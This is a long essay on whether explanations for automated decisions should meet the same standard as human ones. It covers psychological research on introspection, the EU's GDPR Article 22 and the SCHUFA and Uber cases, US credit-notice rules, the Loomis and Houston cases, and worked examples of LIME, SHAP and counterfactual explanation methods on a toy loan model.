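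A loan officer working from a form is in much the same position as someone comparing homes in a table, but an interviewer has no list of the features that might influence her, and she may not want to know about some of them. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* also links invented explanations to decisions that had little basis. If this holds outside the laboratory, stated reasons are least reliable in close cases, which are often the ones people want to challenge.

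So the first premise is too sweeping, because how well people can report their reasons depends on the decision. Von Eckhardt (2017) notes in *Introspection, psychology of* that the psychologists Ericsson and Simon tried to identify the conditions under which such reports are reliable.

### Judges before lunch

Judges have more training in giving reasons than almost anyone, but Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this training protects them from bias. They cite a 2018 review by McEwen and colleagues that found prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, even when they try their best to be impartial. They also point out that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so a large part of the decision escapes review.

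The best-known study of outside influences on judges, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), covers more than 1,100 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole applications. No judge would give hunger as a reason for refusing parole, but the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero before the next food break. After the break, it returned to about 65 per cent.

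Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish with one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will therefore produce some of the same drop in favourable rulings, even without being hungry. The study is thus poor evidence of how much hunger matters, although it doesn't show that the judges' written reasons were complete.

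Nobody could have settled the dispute by reading the rulings one at a time. Researchers had to compare many cases and guess what would have happened if a judge had heard the same prisoner at another hour. Models have an advantage over people here, because a bank can resubmit Nora's loan application with one fact changed and see whether the score changes, and the first submission will not affect the second. The stocking experiment needed 52 shoppers to reveal an effect that none of them could report, but the bank can run a similar experiment on a single applicant.

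### What happens after someone gives a reason

Even an inaccurate reason can be useful. If a loan officer tells Nora that he refused her because she had changed jobs three times, she or his colleagues can ask whether he would have counted the changes against her if each had been a promotion. His answer may reveal that he wrongly assumed her employers had dismissed her.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this questioning achieves much. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason. But the empty reason helped only when she wanted to copy five pages, not twenty, so people seem to pay more attention when they have something to lose.

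People who give a reason also commit themselves to it, as Schauer argues about courts. Some philosophers of mind go further and hold that people shape their own minds by describing them, which they call mindshaping. A manager who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience takes on the role of someone who cares about experience. She will tend to act on that reason later, because her colleagues will criticise her if she hires an equally inexperienced person the next week. Even if the reason was false when she gave it, it may become true of her later decisions.

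There is some evidence that explaining a choice can change what a person later prefers. In follow-up experiments on choice blindness, people who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when asked again. In a study of political opinions, a similar change was still present a week later, especially among people who had argued for the view the experimenters had wrongly attributed to them. But in the Singapore study, the changed preference lasted minutes and was gone after days or weeks. The effect may therefore depend on what the choice is about and whether anyone will hold the person to it.

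A typical program for explaining a scoring model has no such effect on the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. An explanation program may then wrongly report that a prisoner's age raised his score. The report changes nothing in the model, so the next prisoner may get the same false explanation. (Language models both act and write reasons, and researchers have tested separately how well the two match.)

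This difference between people and scoring models is real, but it helps the decision subject less than it first seems. If the officer's real reason for refusing Nora was her accent, his later consistency about job changes won't get her the loan. When a bank uses a model, the bank can also make the commitment itself, for example by having staff review every case in which the model's output conflicts with the reasons in the bank's earlier letters. Verfassungsblog argues partly on these lines for keeping the existing human standard of explanation in public administration. An agency that has to explain its decision in ordinary language remains responsible for that decision, whatever software it used, and people can question the agency about it.

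Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* agrees with Babic and colleagues that good justifying reasons are enough, arguing that human motives are hidden anyway. But those motives sometimes come to light, as they did in the census case.

### One flaw in many cases

Suppose twenty loan officers each decide 500 applications a year, and one of them unfairly marks down people who change jobs. His prejudice can affect 500 applicants a year. If the bank replaces all twenty officers with a model that has the same flaw, it can affect all 10,000, and an applicant who tries another branch will face the same flaw again.

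Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions reach just as far. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They add that the required level of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. This principle is sensible, but accepting it means granting much of what their opponents want. If a model decides 10,000 cases and an officer decides 500, the model would need to be more transparent. A supreme court also publishes its reasons, so other lawyers can challenge them. On the other hand, a bank that finds a flaw in its model can remove it everywhere at once, while it might never find a prejudiced officer.

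Models also make mistakes that people would not expect. Hill accepts that human minds are opaque but argues that they are opaque in a stable and uniform way, because they evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different goals. His extreme example is the fear, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips while carrying out an instruction. No human official would do that, even though human minds are opaque too. His everyday example is that people are racist in predictable ways, while a model might disadvantage a racial group in new ways that are harder to detect.

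Hill makes human prejudice sound more uniform than it is. A prejudice that is obvious in one country may be invisible to a visitor from another, and a stable prejudice can do harm for centuries. People may also overestimate how well they understand one another. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports on researchers who argue that we "delude ourselves" about understanding human decision-makers, and that stricter demands on more accurate algorithms may harm society. The magazine stresses that the algorithms must first be shown to be more accurate.

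Still, human prejudices are familiar, which helps people know what to look for. If an officer turns Nora down after a brief meeting, she can suspect that her accent, clothes or race influenced the decision, and a lawyer will know how to investigate each. She is unlikely to suspect that a model took into account how fast she scrolled through an online form. The bank therefore has to search for influences that neither its customers nor its staff would think of, and asking the model for the kind of reason an officer would give may not reveal them.

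### When somebody has to look inside

In October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software designed to stabilise the aircraft pushed the nose down. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash to defend a double standard. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which an explanation in terms of beliefs leaves out.

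Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design explanations are sometimes right for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, explaining the swearing by what he wanted to say would be misleading. But engineers can usually examine and change a machine's design, while neuroscientists only partly understand the brain. People are also responsible for the machines they design in a way that they are not for each other's brains. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should expect more transparency from machines because more is possible. They also mention privacy, which might protect a person from intrusive inspection but does not protect a machine.

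The crash shows that someone must be able to look inside a system, but not that everyone the system affects needs a design explanation. If a fault in the bank's software drops a digit from Nora's income, an engineer has to find it, while Nora needs to know that the bank had her income wrong.

Their second argument is about models to which nobody can sensibly attribute beliefs. For example, a neural network might look for dogs in pictures made up of 1,200 coloured dots, and its output might depend on the value of one dot raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity. A simpler model could approximate the network and provide an explanation in familiar words, but nobody could check whether the words matched what the network was computing. Günther and Kasirzadeh think only design explanations are possible for such models.

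This is a good objection to Zerilli and colleagues, who assume that explanations at the level of beliefs and aims are generally available. It is less of a problem for a loan model whose inputs have names, like income, although a large model may combine them in ways that have no name. But if a bank's model were like the dog detector, a complete description of its design would meet the stricter standard without giving Nora a reason she could respond to, and the bank would do better to use another model.

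### A right against people and machines alike

Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) defend what they call the symmetry thesis, that there is nothing morally special about an automated decision as such. On this view, people do not have a right to explanation just because a machine made the decision. One reason they give is that no decision is purely automated, since people choose the data and thresholds and decide to use the system. Another is that human decisions can be just as objectionable. They imagine an overworked, unsympathetic doctor who tells a patient by phone that he has heart problems and needs surgery, without explaining further. The patient has as strong a claim to an explanation as he would if software had made the diagnosis.

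They base the claim on deliberative agency, the ability to make judgments and plans for one's own reasons. The patient cannot decide whether to have the operation or get a second opinion unless he knows why the doctor recommends it. Withholding that explanation is wrong for much the same reason as lying, because it stops him from choosing what he is really doing. He needs to know the reasons for surgery, so a technical account of how software analysed his scan would not be enough.

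The right has two conditions. The missing knowledge must matter to a person's central beliefs or plans, and some other person or institution must have it or be responsible for providing it. Not knowing about a closed road may make someone late, but that is too trivial to create a right. A person also has no right to be told a fact about physics that nobody knows. The second condition does not excuse a bank that chose a model it cannot interpret, because the bank is still responsible for providing the reasons.

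Jongepier and Keymolen accept that automated decisions threaten deliberative agency more often than human decisions do, because people usually understand software less well than they understand each other. Symmetry therefore permits different precautions for people and machines, as long as the precautions serve the same right.

The charge of a double standard overlooks one remedy. Institutions that demand too much of models compared with people could demand more of people instead of less of models. The minister in Doody had to start giving reasons because the old standard for human decisions was too low. An employer that learns its interviewers confuse a candidate's accent with her manner has grounds to change how they interview, whether or not it buys a hiring model.

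If an officer refuses Nora, the bank should tell her the ground on which he acted and be ready to defend it. It owes her the same if it used a model, because the refusal matters just as much to her plans. But the bank has to establish the ground differently in each case. It can question the officer, check his answer against her file and compare his decisions with his colleagues'. With the model, it has to vary the inputs, look for influences that no officer would have considered, and make a member of staff answerable for the reason the bank gives her.

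## What the law demands of automated decisions

Under American credit law, a bank must be ready to tell a rejected applicant its main reasons, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. When software makes a decision without real human involvement, European data protection law gives the people affected rights that someone refused by a loan officer may lack. Most of the American and European rules require a description of how the decision was made, but very few require the decision-maker to show that it was right.

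| Rule | Who must explain | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a credit bureau | On request, at least for solely automated decisions with significant effects | The logic involved and the consequences for the person |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | On request, if automated processing played a part in assessing the borrower | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision |
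| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | On request, if a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects someone | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | After a refusal, with or without a model | The specific principal reasons |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The organisation using the technology | Within 30 days of an adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | The decision and the technology's role in it |

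### The dispute over Article 22

A French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and an EU directive generalised the idea in 1995 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept it.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) separately lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

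Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the next year that it did not. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps judges interpret the law but is not binding. In their view, Article 15 gave people a general account of how a system works, but not an explanation of why it had reached a particular decision.

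Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted that the system can be separated so neatly from the decision. Their doubt is clearly justified for the two-feature loan model described earlier, because anyone who has the formula, the threshold and her own record can work out why the bank refused her. When a model has thousands of features, a general account of it may not help her understand her own case, so it matters a good deal which reading a court adopts.

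### Who decides when a bank buys a score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to meet their obligations. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

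In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because the lender that refused the credit usually could not explain the score, and the credit bureau that could explain it denied having made a decision. After the ruling, the bureau must provide the explanation if its score determines the outcome.

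This is a legal version of the test in the first section, which measures how often the person receiving a score departs from it. But the applicant would struggle to apply the test because she cannot see what happens inside the bank.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court said more about the explanation itself in C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found them not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency lost its appeal, but the office responsible for enforcing the order thought the agency had already explained enough. The customer went to a Vienna court, which referred the dispute to the Court.

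The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

If the bank refused Nora under its two-feature model, a letter containing only the formula would describe the model completely but fail the Court's standard. A letter saying that her two missed payments raised her risk above the limit, and that she would have passed with only one, would come much closer to meeting it.

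The words "actually applied" rule out a rationalisation like the branch manager's letter about Nora's debts, but they do not require the bank to defend its use of missed payments. The Court wanted explanations to help people contest decisions, yet it specified a causal explanation, which is quite different from the legal argument that Górski thinks a refused applicant needs.

Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may therefore never see the disputed weights. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

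### Four wins for SCHUFA

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the same questions on 21 October 2026. SCHUFA had sent four people letters in 2023 listing their data, the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. They wanted to know how SCHUFA had combined these into a score. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more.

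SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Federal Court sent the cases back to Dresden. It held that a person has a right to an explanation of a score only if the score was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as the refusal of a contract. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a January order by another regional appeal court, had likewise held that merely producing or passing on a score does not trigger Article 22.

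The rest of the Federal Court's reasoning helps applicants more than the result suggests. At first, an applicant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the courts will then presume the score was decisive. The written judgments name six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

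If the right applies, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It cannot refuse by saying in general terms that its method is secret, and the 2023 letters do not explain enough. The Dresden court still has to decide how much detail is necessary. The Federal Court also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers' own information. No bank receives that score, so it is hard to see what decision could depend on it.

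Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can find out how the scoring system works only after it has harmed them. Someone who wants to improve her score before applying for a mortgage has to apply, be refused and then ask. This seriously limits what Vredenburgh calls planning. The Court's reading does fit the text, which ties the information to decisions under Article 22, though the words "at least in those cases" leave some room for a wider duty.

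SCHUFA has since changed its model. The older system used more than 250 criteria across six scores for different industries, according to lecture slides by Blasek (2025), while the new score has twelve published criteria. SCHUFA says its move towards transparency began in 2022, before the European ruling, so the courts may not have prompted the change. Still, it is hard to argue that a lender needs hundreds of criteria when the country's main credit bureau has chosen to use twelve.

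A new scoring rule in Germany's data protection statute also took effect on 20 November 2026. Blasek's slides describe an earlier draft, which lapsed with the previous parliament. It would have required a bureau to name the criteria that most influenced a score and explain what the score meant. Such a duty would answer part of Hubrig's complaint if people could use it before anyone refused them.

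### Uber's missing reviewers

Article 22 applies only where the processing is "solely" automated, so companies have a reason to put a person somewhere in the procedure. EU data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 that a token human review does not take a decision outside the article. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in April 2023, when drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud asked how it had decided. Uber pointed to its staff's involvement, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

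In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over the deactivation of drivers' accounts. The case began with a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and to temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It found that no human was involved in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the authority also faulted Uber for not informing drivers adequately. Uber called the fine disproportionate, said that its policies include human reviews, and announced an appeal.

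The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, so a company now has a strong reason to employ real reviewers. But a driver may not learn more as a result. If a manager reviews the file carefully before removing him, the decision is no longer solely automated, and he loses the clearest basis under the GDPR for demanding an explanation.

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, people who work through apps have a right to reasons even when a human reviews the software's decision. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons for it. Workers can also ask for an explanation of decisions that software merely supported. The directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

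### Newer European rights

The revised Consumer Credit Directive makes a similar change for borrowers. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever assessing a borrower "involves" automated processing, so it applies even when a loan officer consults a score and then makes the decision himself. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

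The rules apply from 20 November 2026. A directive binds member states, which must turn it into national law before a borrower can rely on it against a private bank. The deadline for doing so was 20 November 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). That committee report on the German bill is dated 15 April 2026, almost five months after the deadline.

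Under the directive, the lender has to give the explanation even if a bureau produced the score. This spares Nora from being sent back and forth between the two, but the lender can explain only what the bureau has told it. A careful lender will have to demand better information from the bureau, and it is in a much stronger position to do so than she is. The review is the closest the directive comes to requiring a justification, because someone at the lender has to decide again whether the refusal should stand.

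Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends beyond credit to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, public benefits and the courts. A person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone refused a loan would normally look to the credit rules first.

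"The main elements of the decision" could mean more than how the model works. If a benefits office stops a man's payments after its system flags him, the main elements would presumably include the flag, the rule he broke and the facts the office relied on. Such an explanation would be closer to the reasons given for an ordinary administrative decision, but the article does not explicitly require the office to show that the rule or its use of the system is sound.

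The right's start date is less clear. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but a Digital Omnibus amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for the high-risk systems in question to 2 December 2027. The Commission's proposal for that delay covered the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so under that wording its date does not change. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. A company could therefore argue that the right applies to no systems until December 2027. The opposite reading, that the right applies from August 2026, is at least as natural because the Act already lists the high-risk uses. Still, someone refused a job in the meantime cannot be sure of getting an explanation.

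The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which data protection authorities read as a prohibition with exceptions. The proposal would have turned the article into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and would have let companies automate a decision about a contract even where a person could have made it. Member states' governments settled their position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). This part of the package has not become law, so the old Article 22 remains in force.

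Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. People in Britain have therefore lost much of their protection against automated decisions but still have most of their earlier ways to challenge them. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

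### The American lender's letter

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application and either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This rule does not mention models. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be the principal ones. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the necessary score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

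The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. In the commentary's example, a lender that refused a car loan because of the car's age must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the age has to do with repayment. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If an online lender marked Nora down for scrolling quickly through its form, it would have to mention the scrolling in its letter, but not why it thinks fast scrollers default.

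The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so the lender has to choose. One method it accepts is to compare her points on each factor with the average of applicants who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average of all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard:

| Factor | Nora's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
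|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Payment record | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 30 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, Nora is furthest behind on her payment record, where she trails by 25 points, compared with 10 on income. Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on income, where she trails by 25 points, compared with 20 on her payment record. Both answers are accurate, and the commentary allows either. A letter can list all the factors when there are three, but when there are sixty and it has room for four, the choice of comparison may determine whether it mentions her income.

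In a circular of May 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the duty to complex models. A lender may not use technology for credit decisions if it is too opaque for the lender to identify specific reasons, and that opacity is no defence for failing to give them. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau addressed its sample form, a checklist of common reasons. Ticking the nearest box is not enough if the true reason is different or more specific. If a bank cuts a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she uses, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

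These circulars are now weak authority. They set out the bureau's reading of the law but are not binding by themselves, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 of its guidance documents. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so a change of guidance cannot repeal it. But applicants can no longer count on a federal agency that is eager to enforce it against lenders with complicated models.

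### A sentence in Wisconsin and a dismissal in Houston

Outside credit decisions, Americans who challenge a public body's model usually have to rely on constitutional due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Two cases a year apart show that the outcome depends heavily on what other information the decision-maker had.

Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, rated him high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the tool's owner would not disclose its formula.

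In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS risk score. Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score, and the trial judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without it. But the court required reports containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. A judge may not let the score determine the sentence and must give other factors that independently support the sentence.

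Checking the inputs would have let Loomis find a wrong conviction in his record, but not a badly chosen weight or a mistake in the program. The requirement of independent factors also has a weakness, because a judge whom the score has persuaded can usually find something else in the file to support a long sentence. The resulting justification does not show that the score made no difference. The trial judge said that it made none, but psychologists have found such self-reports unreliable.

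Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district, like Washington's, used value-added scores, and it tried to remove teachers who scored badly. A private company, SAS, produced the scores with secret software. The teachers' expert got limited access to the software but could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores and said it would not correct mistakes once it had the results, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's. In May 2017, a federal judge noted this "house-of-cards fragility" and ruled that the due process claim could go to trial, since the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

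The judge did not order SAS to reveal its program. He reasoned that if a public agency cannot use a secret program fairly, the remedy is to drop the policy and keep the program secret. He also rejected the teachers' claim that it was irrational to use the scores at all. The Constitution required a way to detect mistakes, but not proof that value-added scores were a good measure of teaching. In October the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not verify.

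The Houston ruling is closer to the reasoning in Doody than the Wisconsin one is, because in both Houston and Doody the people affected could not discover whether the process had gone wrong. But it came from a trial judge at an early stage of the case, so other courts need not follow it. It also depended on the teachers having a legally protected interest in keeping their jobs. An at-will employee of a private company could not have brought the claim.

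### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and never put it into practice. On 14 May 2026 the state repealed and replaced it, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and basic public services.

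An organisation that uses automated technology for such decisions must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to send them a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it, and to say how they can get more information. They can also correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the law. The 2024 act would have required the organisation to state the reasons for an unfavourable decision. Describing the technology's role is easier, because an employer can truthfully write that software ranked the applicants and a manager interviewed the top ten, without saying why an applicant such as Kyle Behm came eleventh.

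Colorado's law applies only if the technology "materially influences" the decision, and the state attorney general has been drafting rules on what that means. This threshold is much lower than that of the EU's Article 22, because a score can meet it even when a person makes the decision. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, apply only where the technology replaces human decision-making or comes close to doing so. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. A company that shows scores to managers with real discretion may therefore have to explain decisions to the people affected in Colorado but not in California.

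Businesses want Colorado's rules to be narrower. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft goes beyond the statute. The Chamber also asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

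Whatever the final wording, a person who receives no explanation, or a useless one, cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 an organisation generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The attorney general's office has said that while companies adapt it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which are unlikely to include a vague letter to one rejected tenant.

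## What can be extracted from a scoring model

Before a bank can tell an applicant why it refused her, it has to find out what its model did. If the model is a short formula, a clerk can do this with a calculator. If it combines hundreds of decision trees, developers usually use a separate program that runs the model on many altered applications and summarises how the scores change. Three kinds of program are common, and a reader can follow all three by hand on a very small model.

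Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on two facts: whether they have a steady job and whether they have lived at their address for a long time. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50.

| Steady job | Long residence | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.40 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Approve |

Tomas has neither, so he scores 0.30 and the lender refuses him. In this example, the lender's staff have never seen this table and can only submit applications and read the scores, as they would with a large model.

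### Fitting a simpler model nearby

The method called LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* The program makes copies of Tomas's application with some of the facts changed and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, giving more influence to the copies that are most like the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

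Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score for it, π(z) is a weight for how close the copy is to Tomas, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows as g becomes more complicated.

If nearly all the weight goes to the closest copies, a steady job and a long residence are each worth 0.10, because either one alone would raise Tomas's score from 0.30 to 0.40. If all four possible applications count equally, each fact is worth 0.25. If the weight halves with every changed fact, each is worth 0.20. The lender's model does not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be, so whoever runs the program has to choose.

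LIME can still help developers find faults that an accuracy figure alone would not reveal. Ribeiro and his co-authors tried it on a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was correct on 94 per cent of new messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism.

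### Dividing the score among the features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program starts from the score of a reference person, swaps in Tomas's facts one at a time, and records how much the score moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on which fact came before it, the program averages over every possible order. With n features, the share of feature i is

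φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have Tomas's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a reference person with a steady job and a long residence scores 0.80. If the program removes the job first, the score falls by 0.40, and removing the residence then lowers it by another 0.10. In the other order, removing the residence lowers the score by 0.40 and removing the job lowers it by 0.10. The average change for each feature is therefore −0.25, and the two averages add up to the full drop from 0.80 to 0.30.

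Another reference person has a job but, like Tomas, has moved recently, and scores 0.40. Compared with this person, the job gets −0.10 and the residence gets 0, since the two do not differ in it. In practice, programs average over many reference people. If half of them have both advantages and half have only the job, the job gets −0.175 and the residence −0.125.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley's formula meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. A feature missing from the application must get no share. If a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination, its share must not fall. These conditions determine how to divide the gap, but not which reference person to use. American lenders have a similar freedom when they choose whom to compare a refused applicant with.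 In Tomas's case, the choice of reference person determines whether his residence counts at all.

### Searching for a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed a different approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their program looks for an altered application x′ that gets the desired score y′ and is as close as possible to the real application x. It does so by making

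λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first part measures how far the altered application is from the desired score, and the second how much the program has changed. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The search returns one answer for Tomas: he would have got the loan with both a steady job and a long residence. It returns more than one for Nora, whose bank uses the two-feature model from the first section. Either one fewer missed payment or about 26,000 more in income would bring her under the bank's risk limit.

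Which of these is closer depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and her co-authors suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies among the people in the data. If missed payments typically vary by one and incomes by 10,000, the change in payments has a distance of 1 and the change in income has a distance of 2.6, so the program reports the missed payment. If incomes vary by 30,000, the distance for income falls to about 0.9 and the program reports income instead, even though the model and Nora's record are the same.

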